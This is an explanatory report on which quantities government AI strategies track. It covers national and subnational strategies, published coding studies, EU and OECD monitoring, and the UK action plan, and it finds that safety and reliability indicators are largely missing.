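# What state and national AI strategies measure, and whether any track safety or reliability

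## AI strategies and the kinds of things they can measure

An artificial intelligence (AI) strategy is a government document that sets aims and actions for AI over several years. Some governments call it a plan, policy, mission or roadmap, with little difference in meaning. In these documents, AI means any computer system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. This includes models that pick out suspicious tax returns and chatbots on public websites.

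Canada published what most observers regard as the first national strategy in 2017. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states and found 95 national strategies by the end of 2025, with 30 more in preparation. Many provinces and regions, including Germany's Länder, have written their own. Counting strategies measures only intentions, and Stanford HAI gives this caution about the map of national strategies in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field. To learn whether a strategy is working, a government has to choose something to measure, and that choice determines what officials must report on and what they can leave unexamined. It can count new AI companies or civil servants who use a chatbot. It can also count wrong answers, people harmed, and systems that staff tested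 before launch.

### What a strategy contains and who writes it

*Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), a World Bank handbook for officials, uses "strategy" for a vision and its priorities and "policy" for the rules and programmes that carry out the vision, though it acknowledges that people often use the two words interchangeably. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical national strategy first assesses the country's strengths and weaknesses in AI, then lists actions under headings such as research, education, digital infrastructure, ethics and regulation, and use in particular sectors. It adds that most strategies stay aspirational, without a roadmap for carrying them out or a way of tracking progress.

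EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint examination by twelve national audit offices, found that only six of the countries had an approved strategy devoted to AI. Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia had included AI in a wider digital strategy, Israel was running a standalone initiative, and Albania was still drafting a strategy. Lithuania had drafted one in 2019, but its government never approved it. This matters for measurement because the auditors associate approved, dedicated strategies with budgets and clear performance indicators, while unapproved drafts are not binding.

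*An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), a survey for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, found that the work is most often led by ministries for information technology, for economics or finance, and for education, science and innovation. Some governments create a separate AI office, and many appoint a council of experts to advise. Authorship in the US states is more mixed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) lists, among others, a governor's task force in Oklahoma that wrote a strategy for state agencies, a Senate study committee in Georgia, and legislative task forces in Kentucky and Oregon. Authorship probably influences which measures a document includes, because an economics ministry already has figures on jobs and investment and a legislative committee usually does not.

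### Why states and provinces matter

In a federal country, much of a national AI strategy concerns services that the national government does not run. *Governing AI in Federal Systems* (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026) reports on a workshop of 17 experts from nine federations. According to the paper, the federal government usually sets a direction on matters such as education, rights and service delivery. It is then up to the states or provinces, which hold the powers in many of those areas, to put it into practice, and they may decline. EUROSAI adds that a national plan in such a country may apply only to the federal administration.

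US states administer unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. German Länder run schools and most policing, and Canadian provinces are responsible for hospitals. Mistakes by AI systems in these services quickly affect people, who may lose a payment, get a visit from the police or wait longer for treatment.

US states wrote strategies to govern their use of AI without waiting for federal action, according to *2026 Federal Advocacy Priorities* (2026), a statement from NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) analyses guidance from 35 states and describes their education departments as working in parallel without coordinating.

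States' capacity is uneven. Whittington and colleagues point to Goiás, the first Brazilian state to pass its own AI laws, while some other states have barely begun. They say a lack of state and local capacity is one reason federations don't carry out everything they announce. In the United States, *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) by Code for America, a non-profit that works on public services, finds that most states are early in adopting AI and very few have built it into core operations with robust measurement.

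### Growth strategies and government-use strategies

State governments write AI strategies for two rather different purposes. A growth strategy aims to attract AI companies, research and skilled jobs. A government-use strategy sets out how the government's own agencies will buy, use and control AI. *Subnational Practices in AI Policy* (Klaus and Polsky 2023), a guide to what cities, states and regions were doing, found that these governments shared both purposes. They wanted to make public services more efficient and more trusted, and to attract AI business. Their other shared goals were preventing bias and influencing the companies that supply AI.

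*Regulating AI* (2026), which codes US state policy documents, similarly separates the two. One code covers the wish to compete with other states and lead in innovation, and another, for government operations, covers possible uses by state agencies, rules for purchasing and monitoring, and staff training. In *Are US States Ready for the AI Economy*, a survey of state economic and workforce officials by the consultancy BCG, 88% called AI crucial to their state's competitiveness, but fewer than 10% reported a well-defined strategy for its economic impact.

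Many documents mix the two purposes, but the distinction affects how to interpret a missing measure. The lack of an error rate is unsurprising in a plan for attracting startups, since the state does not operate the startups' products. The same omission is serious in a plan for using AI to decide benefit claims, because the state operates the system and the people affected usually cannot take their claims elsewhere. Some growth strategies also call for AI in public services, so the omission can matter there too.

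### Indicators, targets and the results chain

An indicator is a quantity that a government commits to tracking, such as the number of AI startups. A target is an indicator with a value to reach by a set date. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya also ask for a baseline, the value at the start, so that people can tell how much of the final figure is progress. In their summary of Rwanda's 2023 AI policy, the indicator for skills is the number of professionals trained in data and AI. To turn that into a target, a government would have to add something like "10,000 by 2028" (an invented figure).

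Evaluators place indicators along a results chain. Inputs are the money, staff and data a programme uses, and activities are what people do with them. Outputs are the resulting products or services, outcomes are the changes they bring about, and impacts are the broader changes that follow in the long run. For a training programme, the chain might run from a budget to courses, graduates, graduates in AI jobs and eventually a more productive economy. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya advise governments to build their results frameworks around outcomes and impacts. Outputs are easier to count, though, because an agency controls them and has the records.

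A principle such as "Our use of AI will be responsible" falls outside this chain because it expresses a value, and no observation could show how far a government had fallen short of it. Faveri and Bhasin draw a related distinction, sorting the contents of strategies into goals, approaches and principles. They found that 68 of the 74 national strategies they coded mention ethical use of AI, and they warn of "ethics washing", the adoption of ethical language without substantive follow-through.

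The World Bank handbook's sample framework includes a principle in its objective but doesn't measure it. The objective is to "accelerate responsible AI innovation and adoption in the private sector". The headline indicator is the share of firms that offer AI-based services. Below it are the number of small firms running AI pilots, the number of people the pilots reach, the growth in AI investment by small firms, and the growth in employees at firms that use AI. None of these measures whether firms use AI responsibly, and all five could rise even if many deployments were careless. The handbook presents the framework as simplified, and a full version could include more indicators.

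### Six classes of measure and three grades

Nearly everything a government might measure about AI falls into one of six classes. An economic measure counts jobs, startups, investment, revenue or trained workers. An adoption measure counts the firms, agencies, employees or services that use AI. A benefit measure records the intended results of that use, such as hours or money saved, faster service or user satisfaction. A safety measure counts harms and near-harms, or the tests that staff run to prevent them. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does so. A reliability measure records how often a system is right and working, through error rates, overturned decisions, failures and decline over time. A measure of oversight capacity covers the staff, budget, legal authority and completed reviews with which a government supervises AI.

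Some cases fall near the boundary between categories. User satisfaction belongs with benefits, since people can be happy with a wrong answer until it causes them a problem. A wrong answer that harms nobody counts only against reliability, but if someone acts on it and loses money, it is also an incident. A test that a project team runs on its own system is a safety measure, while a review that a supervising office completes indicates oversight capacity.

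Oversight capacity also requires more than a designated body. All the countries in the EUROSAI audit reported having a dedicated body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and all reported a shortage of AI experts. The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, a framework for governments' own use of AI, likewise treats skills and investment as necessary alongside rules and accountability.

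In the same audit, six countries reported the measures they use to judge individual AI projects. Five measured productivity, workload or the efficient use of resources, three measured adoption, two measured accuracy or error rates, and one had a security indicator. The sample is small and covers projects rather than strategies, but these countries measured benefits much more often than reliability.

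For each class, a strategy can earn one of three grades:

- Numeric target: the government commits to a value by a date.
- Tracked or promised without a number: the government undertakes to measure something, or to report on it, but names no value.
- Absent: the document contains no measure in that class, whatever principles it contains.

The sentence "the state will publish a yearly count of AI incidents" earns the middle grade, while "the state is committed to safe AI" leaves the safety class graded absent. The grades cover only what is written in a strategy. An agency may test its systems thoroughly without mentioning it there, or publish error rates in an inventory, which is a government's list of the AI systems it uses. A numeric target is not always the best grade. A target of zero incidents gives staff a reason not to report any, so for incidents an honest count with no target may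 be more useful.

### An invented example: a benefits chatbot

The following case and its numbers are invented. A state's social services department launches a chatbot that answers questions about who qualifies for food assistance and how to apply. The state's AI strategy includes some classes of measures for the chatbot but not others. After the first year, the state auditor fills the gaps by checking the answers in 500 randomly chosen conversations against the benefit rules and tracing what happened to people who had complained.

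| Class | Measure | Grade in the strategy | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Jobs at the local firm that built the chatbot | Numeric target: 40 by year's end | 45 |
| Adoption | Conversations in the year | Numeric target: 200,000 by year's end | 260,000 |
| Benefit | Average wait on the department's telephone line | Tracked without a number | 9 minutes, down from 22 |
| Safety | Households that lost a payment after following a wrong answer | Absent | 37, found by the auditor |
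| Reliability | Share of conversations with a wrong answer | Absent | 90 of 500, or 18% |
| Oversight capacity | Reviews of the chatbot by the state technology office | Promised without a number | 1, by a part-time official |

The chatbot is a success by the standards of its own strategy, because it beat both numeric targets and the telephone queue is shorter. But its 18% error rate, estimated from a sample of 500, implies that about 46,800 of its 260,000 conversations included a wrong answer. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is probably between 38,000 and 56,000. At the same error rate, 100,000 conversations would have included about 18,000 with a wrong answer. If the error rate doesn't change, the number of wrong answers rises in proportion to adoption.

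The failure may have made the successful measures look better. A claimant who doubts an answer and asks again adds another conversation to the total, and EUROSAI found repeat contacts among the usage figures that governments use to judge real projects. The telephone line may be quieter partly because people who received a confident wrong answer saw no need to call. The 37 households are a minimum, since the auditor could trace only people who had complained, and someone who wrongly believes that they do not qualify has little reason to complain.

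If the state had promised in its strategy that no more than 5% of a quarterly sample would contain a wrong answer, somebody would have had to draw the sample, and the department would have known about the problem within three months of launch. The check takes a few days of a caseworker's time.

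## Published studies that coded AI strategies

One reader can use the six classes and three grades to assess a strategy in an afternoon. To find patterns across dozens of strategies, researchers use content analysis, which means asking the same questions of every document and counting the answers. Most teams that have done this for AI strategies looked at the topics governments discuss, but Pelissari and colleagues looked at what governments measure. Their article is therefore the most relevant to whether anyone tracks safety, and it needs the closest check.

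### How content analysis works

A study's findings depend partly on which documents it includes. Faveri and Bhasin accepted only national documents that dealt strictly with AI, which excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for one sector or for the civil service. They also left out strategies whose text they could not obtain and 11 that were not in English, which took them from 95 countries with a strategy to 74 coded documents. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a comparison of the Gulf monarchies' strategies, included Arabic texts, which professional translators translated and then translated back to check for shifts in meaning.

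The next step is a codebook, a list of things to look for with a definition of each. Researchers can write it beforehand or build it up as they read, but the results can cover only what it includes. Faveri and Bhasin's codebook has entries for "Safe and Responsible AI" and for mentions of reliability, but none for an indicator, a target or an incident. They found that mentions of reliability rose notably after 2020. A strategy is given that code if it mentions reliability, whether or not it commits anyone to measuring an error rate.

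Coding usually means entering a 1 if the document contains an item and a 0 if it does not. Faveri and Bhasin copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet beside each code so that others can check their decisions.

Two careful people will still disagree about some passages, so good studies have a second person code the same documents independently. For *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, two researchers answered 28 yes-or-no questions about each of 36 documents and agreed 86.3% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who ticked boxes at random would often match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

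κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two coders' kappa was 0.73, meaning their agreement covered 73% of the distance from chance agreement (roughly 49%, working backwards) to perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, then gave the codebook to Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, as a further check. It flagged 145 of the 1,080 coded cells, and the researchers accepted 60 of those flags after review. About one cell in 18 therefore still needed changing after the discussion.

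### Indicators in twelve national strategies

Pelissari and colleagues did their work while advising on a revision of Brazil's AI strategy. They started from 56 indicators that a research centre affiliated with Brazil's science ministry drew up. Thirty concern the production of knowledge, such as patents, papers and researchers. Twelve concern the use of AI in places such as farms, schools, public agencies and companies, and eight concern training. The other six cover skills in the job market, international agendas, legislation and technology trends.

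The study looked for these indicators in 13 countries, chosen for leadership in AI, regional spread and similarity to Brazil. South Africa had no strategy, which left Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Mexico, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The study counted how many of the twelve strategies contained each of its 56 indicators, then set cutoffs one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above and below the mean count. It called indicators above the upper cutoff "highly prevalent", those below the lower cutoff "irrelevant", and those in between "prevalent". The matches it lists give a mean of about 1.1 strategies and a standard deviation of about 1.3. The upper cutoff is therefore about 2.4, so an indicator had to appear in at least three strategies to be "highly prevalent". The lower cutoff is negative, so the study replaced it with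 zero, and "irrelevant" meant that no strategy contained the indicator.

Nine indicators reached the top group:

- companies that use AI
- scientific and academic collaboration networks
- AI patents
- AI researchers
- articles and papers on AI
- postgraduates in AI-related fields
- postgraduate programmes in those fields
- technical programming courses
- AI skills that employers ask for in job advertisements

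Three strategies out of twelve is a low bar, and even the most common indicators appeared in only five.

Pelissari and colleagues then took 21 indicators that the starting list lacked from the strategies that used numbers most, including the number of AI startups, revenue from AI products, and public and private investment in research. Together with the nine, these make up their final list of 30. They also found that Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico relied on indicators systematically. France, India and the United Kingdom had none but planned to define some. Australia, China, Chile and the United States had none and did not plan any.

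Sorted into the six classes of measure, the 30 indicators fall out as follows.

| Class | Number | What the indicators count |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 17 | Startups, companies with AI research departments, revenue, investment, researchers, graduates, courses, scholarships, job skills, recruited experts, women and minorities in AI work, competitiveness |
| Adoption | 2 | Companies using AI, social projects |
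| Benefit | 0 | |
| Safety | 0 | |
| Reliability | 0 | |
| Oversight capacity | 0 | |
| Outside the six: research and infrastructure | 9 | Patents, papers, research networks, groups and centres, computing centres, technology transfer hubs, data platforms, open data |
| Outside the six: opinion and principles | 2 | Public sentiment about AI, "ethical pillars" |

Some of these placements are debatable. Someone who regards patents and computing centres as economic would put 26 of the 30 in that class. The four zeros are more certain, because no indicator on the list counts incidents, tests, wrong answers, overturned decisions or the staff who supervise AI. The closest indicators are the "ethical pillars", which refer to values rather than a quantity, and the scale of public sentiment. Sentiment might fall after a scandal, but it would not show who was harmed or how often the system failed.

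Brazil's 2021 strategy includes actions that could be the basis for better measures. One suggests that facial recognition systems bought by public agencies should keep their false positive rate, or how often they match the wrong person, below a certain threshold. This rate is a measure of reliability, but the strategy doesn't give a number for the threshold. Other actions call for impact assessments, prompt investigation of complaints about AI decisions, and statistical reports on AI in public security.

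None of this appears in the list of 30 indicators. When Pelissari and colleagues matched the indicators to the nine themes of Brazil's strategy, they matched only one, on ethical pillars, to public security. To find gaps, they looked for indicators that fitted no theme and found three: revenue from AI products, young research groups and large computing centres. They judged it impractical to compare the indicators with each individual action, which could have required up to 4,050 judgements. That comparison might have shown that no indicator covered the actions on errors and complaints.

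### How far to trust the count

The strategies that Pelissari and colleagues name date mostly from 2016 to 2021, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. Several governments have since replaced theirs, and the current plans may use different measures.

Some of the documents behind the matches are not strategies. For Germany, the article's reference list has a 2024 ministry report on the use of AI in German business, and its link for Canada leads to a 2020 impact assessment. Such reports are meant to present statistics, so they could make a country's strategy look more quantitative than it was. For the United Kingdom, the list has a South Korean ministry's document, probably by mistake.

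Pelissari and colleagues also matched generously. For France and India, they counted initiatives for which they could easily imagine an indicator, and for the United States they counted figures that the documents had not defined as indicators. A statistic that describes the present situation is weaker than a promise to keep tracking it. The difference shows in a European Commission review they cite, which found that Finland, France and Hungary were the only member states with key performance indicators for judging results. Yet Pelissari and colleagues place France among the countries still planning, and they place Germany, which is not on the Commission's list, among the five leaders.

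Their largest apparent error concerns China's 2017 plan, which they describe as containing no quantitative metrics or indicators. The plan sets economic targets for the size of China's core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Correcting this would reduce the group of countries without indicators from four to three and tilt the overall results further toward economic measures.

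Most of these errors affect which countries count as quantitative, but the zeros have a different weakness. The starting list contained no measure of AI harms or errors, and its closest entry was a survey item on whether teachers cover safe and responsible use of the internet. A safety indicator in one of the twelve strategies could therefore enter the final list only through the later search for additions, which Pelissari and colleagues chose by their own judgement of relevance. They took only some of the more than 70 indicators in Argentina's plan. Mexico's plan had several indicators for public services, but the final list has no direct measure of service quality. Safety indicators may have dropped out in the same way. The zeros show that safety measures were not prominent in these strategies, but they don't establish that there were none.

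### The German states

The most detailed coding of subnational documents comes from Germany. For *Subnational AI policy* (2022), Liebig, Güttel and colleagues searched the central websites of all 16 state governments for the German words for artificial intelligence and collected 34 documents from 2016 to 2021, at least one for each state. Some were full AI strategies. The rest were digital strategies or press statements, and the researchers coded only their passages on AI. An earlier working paper on the same material, *AI Federalism* (Jobin, Güttel and colleagues, 2021), included 40 documents, three of them issued jointly by the federal and state governments. The sample can vary by several documents depending on what researchers accept as a state policy.

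Liebig and colleagues built their categories from the texts. The categories include 13 sectors, from agriculture to policing, and three types of location. Another group covers instruments and principles, including leadership claims, investment, legislation, certification and ethical principles, and the last covers rhetoric. None is for indicators, targets or evaluation.

The most common theme was research, closely followed by the economy. The states mainly wanted to move knowledge from universities into companies. They tied AI to their existing industries, such as cars in Baden-Württemberg and finance in Hesse, and several wanted their own AI brand, such as "AI made in Bremen". The strategies also covered ethical principles, sometimes with plans to consult citizens, but the states tended to leave legal matters to the federal government.

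The numbers in the passages that Liebig and colleagues quote measure inputs. Bavaria's government compared its programme with the 20 new professorships it expected from Baden-Württemberg, the 4.5 million euros that Schleswig-Holstein was investing, and the 100 AI professorships planned by the federal government. Neighbouring states can compete on these figures more easily than on how often their AI systems make wrong decisions.

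Liebig and colleagues drew their categories from the documents, so a prominent table of safety targets would probably have produced its own category. The absence of such a category is some evidence that these targets were rare. The evidence is limited because Liebig and colleagues were looking for themes and might have passed over a short list of indicators in an annex. They give no figure for agreement between coders.

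### Other codings of national strategies

A broader sample gives a similar result. A classification of 31 national strategies from 2017 to 2021 lists thirteen functions that they ask the state to perform. All 31 strategies cover human capital, which means training people and attracting talent. Ethics, research and regulation each appear in 24. The other functions are data, support for private companies, AI in public services, public awareness, digital infrastructure, national security, national challenges such as health care, international cooperation and financial support. Monitoring and evaluation are not among the thirteen. The closest material is under regulation, where some strategies propose a framework for assessing risks or a mechanism for monitoring AI's effects on society.

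Topic modelling of the same 31 texts gives three topics, which analysts label "control" (39% of the text), "development" (32%) and "promotion" (28%). The method groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. Control accounts for more than 70% of the text in the strategies of Denmark, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden. A high control share suggests that a government writes a good deal about rules and ethics. It does not show whether the government promises to check that anyone follows them, because the method does not take into account what a sentence commits its writer to.

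Researchers have automated this kind of reading for several years. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) traces the practice to a study that grouped 12 national strategies by their priorities. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents a tool that scores a policy's relevance to five areas, two of which are industrial policy and safety and security. The safety and security score could identify documents worth reading for safety measures, but a document could also score well by stating safety principles without including any measures.

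Studies that coded strategies by hand have mostly focused on aims. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) sorts national policies by 12 strategic objectives, the instruments used to carry them out and the methods governments use to anticipate the future. In *Strategic AI Governance*, Tjondronegoro (2024) compared the strategies of 14 leading nations and found a shared emphasis on responsible AI for the public good. He chose the nations largely by combining five rankings based on government readiness, research publications, investment and companies' use of AI. None of the rankings measured how safely a country used AI, so a country with excellent government oversight but a small AI industry was unlikely to be in the sample.

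*From Vision to Validation* (2025) coded the six Gulf states' national AI strategies and used the results to design a survey, from which it built an index of AI adoption. The survey covered technical infrastructure, organisational readiness and the governance environment. The index includes governance as a condition for adoption.

### US states, Chinese provinces and Indian states

Research on US states is growing quickly, but much of it covers documents other than strategies. *Regulating AI* coded reports from 18 state AI committees, which study the subject and advise lawmakers or governors. It scored how fully each report discussed benefits and risks in nine sectors, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantial discussion. In government services, benefits scored 30 of 36 possible points and risks scored 21. In health, the scores were 23 and 17, and no report mentioned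 any risk from AI in agriculture. This scoring is more informative than yes-or-no coding, which would count a single sentence about risk as much as a chapter on benefits.

The researchers also compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks taken from 65 documents. The category closest to reliability, "lack of capability or robustness", appears in 56% of the catalogue's sources and in four of the 18 committee reports (22%). With so few reports, the gap was not statistically significant. The catalogue's sources were also written to classify risks, so they were more likely to mention this one. Several committees recommended assessing risks before and after a system goes into use, but they often left terms such as "high-risk" undefined. Without a definition, nobody can calculate what share of high-risk systems a state has assessed.

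Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, analysed more than 600 AI bills from state legislatures. Topic modelling produced ten themes. Bills sponsored by Democrats put more weight on oversight and reducing risk, while Republican bills emphasised school curricula, safety and the regulation of content. A bill can create a duty to test or report, which a strategy usually cannot. The themes show what legislators wrote about, but finding which bills require anything to be counted would take a separate reading.

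Researchers studying China have tended to treat provincial policies as data points. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) identifies 1,343 policies from 2016 to 2022 that contain AI-related keywords, and uses the number in force in each province to help explain how much local companies invest in AI. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) uses a trained classifier to label how policy changed between the documents in pairs of related Chinese AI documents. Most pairs come from the provinces, but clear changes of direction are more frequent among central government documents. Faveri and Bhasin cite a 2025 comparison of China and the United States by Zhu and colleagues, which reports that local governments with similar economies and technology may adopt similar approaches independently. None of these studies records what a province promised to measure.

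Coded comparisons of Indian states' plans are harder to find. Faveri and Bhasin recommend extending their method below the national level, such as to Canada's provinces, and adding codes for AI safety frameworks.

### What is written and what is done

Content analysis with a second coder can establish fairly reliably what a government wrote down, but not whether the government then did it. Liebig and colleagues say their study cannot show whether the German states' policies work. A coder would rank a state that publishes a target for testing its AI systems but never tests one above a state that tests every system without saying so in its strategy.

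Documents also leave out the reasons a measure is missing. A strategy might omit an error rate because officials never thought of it, lacked the staff to collect it, or faced an agency's objection to publishing it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* studies North Carolina before, during and after the release of its AI plan. It draws on interviews as well as 49 documents, 29 of them from the state's official bodies, because governance documents record decisions but rarely the limits under which officials made them. After learning about those limits in the interviews, the researchers went back to the documents to look for traces of them.

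## What national plans set out to count

Governments have set new targets and begun reporting on them since publishing the strategies that Pelissari and colleagues compared, and their reports show which of the promised quantities officials went on to measure. Europe is well documented, since the EU put its digital targets into law, the European Commission reports on them every year, and the OECD has asked all 27 member states how they track their own AI strategies.

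### The EU's 75% target

In December 2022 the European Union adopted a decision creating the Digital Decade, a programme of goals for its member states to reach together, nearly all by 2030. Article 4 lists twelve targets, one of which mentions AI. It says that at least 75% of EU enterprises should take up one or more of cloud computing (renting software and processing power over the internet), big data and AI, so a firm that uses the cloud but does not use AI counts. The other eleven targets cover areas such as basic digital skills, fast networks, online public services and the number of unicorns (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars).

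The decision also lists eleven general objectives, some of which concern safety. Member states should promote technology that respects fundamental rights, keep health and public services secure, and become more resilient to cyberattacks. The Commission has to assess progress on these too, but the decision requires it to set key performance indicators (KPIs) only for the twelve targets. The Commission and the member states draw a projected path to each target, each country draws its own, and a country that strays far from its path may face a "structured dialogue" about catching up. No such path exists for the error rates of AI systems.

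The latest figures come from the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026). Its forecasts assume that governments take no further action.

| Technology | Firms using it in 2025 | Forecast for 2030 | When use reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 63.2% | 71.5% | 2033 |
| Cloud (intermediate or sophisticated services) | 46.7% | 60.6% | 2040 or later |
| Data analytics | 39.9% | 51.9% | 2047 |
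| AI | Almost 20% | 54.3% | 2035 or later |

Whether the EU is on track depends on the measure. On the combined measure in the law, use in 2025 was exactly on the projected path. But firms that use AI are only a subset of the 63.2% that count towards the target, and about two-thirds of that group do not use it. The Commission also applies the 75% target to AI alone, and by that standard AI use should have reached 39.1% in 2025, about twice the actual level. AI use is growing fast, though, up from 13.5% in 2024.

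All of these are adoption measures. The Commission's closest measure of risk is a survey question to firms that considered AI but decided against it. Of those firms, 71% cited a lack of expertise, 53% unclear legal consequences and 49% worries about data protection. These are the concerns of firms that did not adopt AI. The Commission gives no matching figure for firms that did, such as how many found serious errors or withdrew a system.

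It does give one figure on oversight capacity. The AI Act, the EU's law on AI, requires every member state to designate market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on AI systems. By 27 April 2026, to the Commission's knowledge, ten of the 27 had done so: Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Slovakia. A country counts once it has named an authority, whether or not the authority has staff or has inspected anything. The last of the Commission's nine recommendations to member states on AI covers oversight and calls for enough technical capacity to handle duties such as incident reporting. The first calls for national strategies built on the "AI-first principle".

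### The Commission's strategy for uptake

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) encourages companies and public bodies to turn to AI when they have a problem to solve, while weighing its benefits and risks. The Commission is committing about €1 billion to the strategy, across sectors from health care to defence.

The strategy's section on trust takes up less than one of its 20 pages. The Commission has set up a help desk for the AI Act and promises guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It says it is doing this because uncertainty about the law slows uptake, so even in this section the safety rules appear largely as an obstacle that firms need help overcoming. The Commission also acknowledges that many member states had not yet set up the authorities the Act requires.

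The health chapter comes closer to measuring reliability. The Commission plans a network of screening centres that will test how well AI tools perform on local patients, and it wants guidelines for monitoring tools after hospitals start using them. Hospitals that do this will produce error rates, but the Commission does not commit to collecting or publishing them.

The *Apply AI Strategy* relies on a new AI Observatory to develop indicators of AI's impact in each sector, follow trends and monitor changes in the labour market. "Impact" could include harm, and the Observatory can draw on statistics about AI's effects on society as well as on business uptake, but its first components concern investment. The European Commission (2026) reports that the Observatory will use a method for estimating public and private investment in AI, developed with the OECD, and the strategy promises a proposal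 for an investment target. There is no similar proposal for a target on incidents or errors.

### How member states follow their own strategies

The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, is the broadest check on whether European governments monitor their plans. The European Commission funded the study and worked on it with the OECD. All 27 member states answered a survey between July and October 2024, and the OECD interviewed officials from 23 of them between September and December. It filled gaps from public documents where it could, then asked each government to confirm its country note. Most of the evidence is therefore self-reported, and some governments answered in much more depth than others.

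By December 2024, 24 of the 27 EU member states had a national AI strategy, and Croatia, Greece and Slovakia were still writing theirs. Only 12 had a dedicated budget for the strategy. More than half said they had evaluated it, but relatively few had published the results. The OECD cites Austria, France and Spain as examples of countries that do publish. Evaluations vary widely, from checks on which actions officials have completed to the French Court of Auditors' 2023 review of the research part of France's strategy.

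Fewer than half of the member states use well-defined KPIs for their AI strategies. The national indicators that the OECD describes fall into three groups.

Some governments count completed actions. Austria's monitor covers 65 measures, of which officials had completed 55, and Malta has 72 action points. Spain's operational indicators track timelines and deliverables, though it also reviews the impact of individual projects every quarter and reports to its Council of Ministers every year. A count of completed actions shows whether officials did what they promised, but an action to launch a chatbot is marked complete on launch day, regardless of how good its answers are.

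Other governments measure the size of the AI economy. France tracks start-ups, investment, adoption and publications. Greece is planning an observatory with indicators on the AI ecosystem, research, education and "success cases", and the OECD mentions no plan to collect cases of failure.

A third group uses the EU's Digital Decade figures, mainly the share of businesses using AI. Croatia, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands rely on them, so the EU's adoption measure becomes their national measure too.

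The OECD's table also conflicts with the findings of Pelissari and colleagues, who put Germany well ahead of France on indicators. The OECD lists Germany as having no specific KPIs, with each ministry monitoring its own actions, while France regularly monitors defined KPIs. France may have caught up in the meantime, but the German entry strengthens the suspicion that the earlier article treated a statistical report as a strategy.

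Czechia is among the more systematic countries. Its ministry of industry and trade tracks contextual indicators, taken from statistical surveys and international rankings, and performance indicators for specific projects. According to the OECD's note on the country, the ministry's 2023 report on the 2019 strategy showed 93 projects under way, 49 completed and 35 goals unachieved. The unachieved goals mainly concerned industry, public administration, research, and the legal and ethical aspects of AI. Work on education and the labour market had gone best.

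The lack of safety indicators partly reflects a lack of measurement in general. Few member states systematically monitor even the number of AI courses and graduates, which are much easier to count than harm. The OECD's summary, *Tracking Europe's progress on AI*, proposes common indicators for the whole EU, and the Commission says member states are already using the stocktake as a baseline for aligning their national plans. Common indicators built from what countries now collect would cover start-ups, investment and adoption, but any measure of errors would have to be new.

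### The United Kingdom's progress report

The British government adopted a plan of 50 actions in January 2025. A year later, it reported that it had met 38 of them (*AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) and MLex, a news service that covers regulation, both found the least progress on regulation, where Lewis Silkin counted only half of the recommendations as met. This does not necessarily mean a delay on safety, because some of the regulatory actions aim to speed AI up, including a "sandbox" in which firms could try out products that current rules hold back.

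The plan has clear economic targets. The government wants to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030 and reports more than a million courses delivered. One person can take several courses, so the first million may represent far fewer than a million people. By the government's count, the five AI Growth Zones, where it helps data centres with planning and power, have brought £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs.

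The most striking adoption figure comes from the National Health Service (NHS), where AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The government says this speeds up diagnosis, but not how often the software misses a tumour or raises a false alarm, or whether radiologists usually catch the mistakes. Each percentage point of error would mean 24,000 scans. Hospitals may well hold these figures, but the government's public progress report does not include them. The government also expects Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents into data, to make the planning process more reliable, but the figure it publishes is the time the tool takes, two minutes.

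The plan's figures for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, are the clearest exception to the European pattern. The institute has tested 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), has over 100 researchers, and received £240 million at the 2025 spending review. The number of models tested is a safety measure, while staff and budget are measures of oversight capacity. The government also funds related work, including £11 million for a fund to develop independent checking of AI systems and £3.6 million to build up regulators' knowledge of AI.

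The count of thirty tests measures output. The number of tests that found a serious problem, and the number of developers who then fixed it, would be more informative. The institute also tests the models of large AI companies, while people whom a public service fails have usually dealt with a particular product, built on one of those models or on something much simpler. A model can pass a test for dangerous capabilities and still give a claimant the wrong rule about housing benefit.

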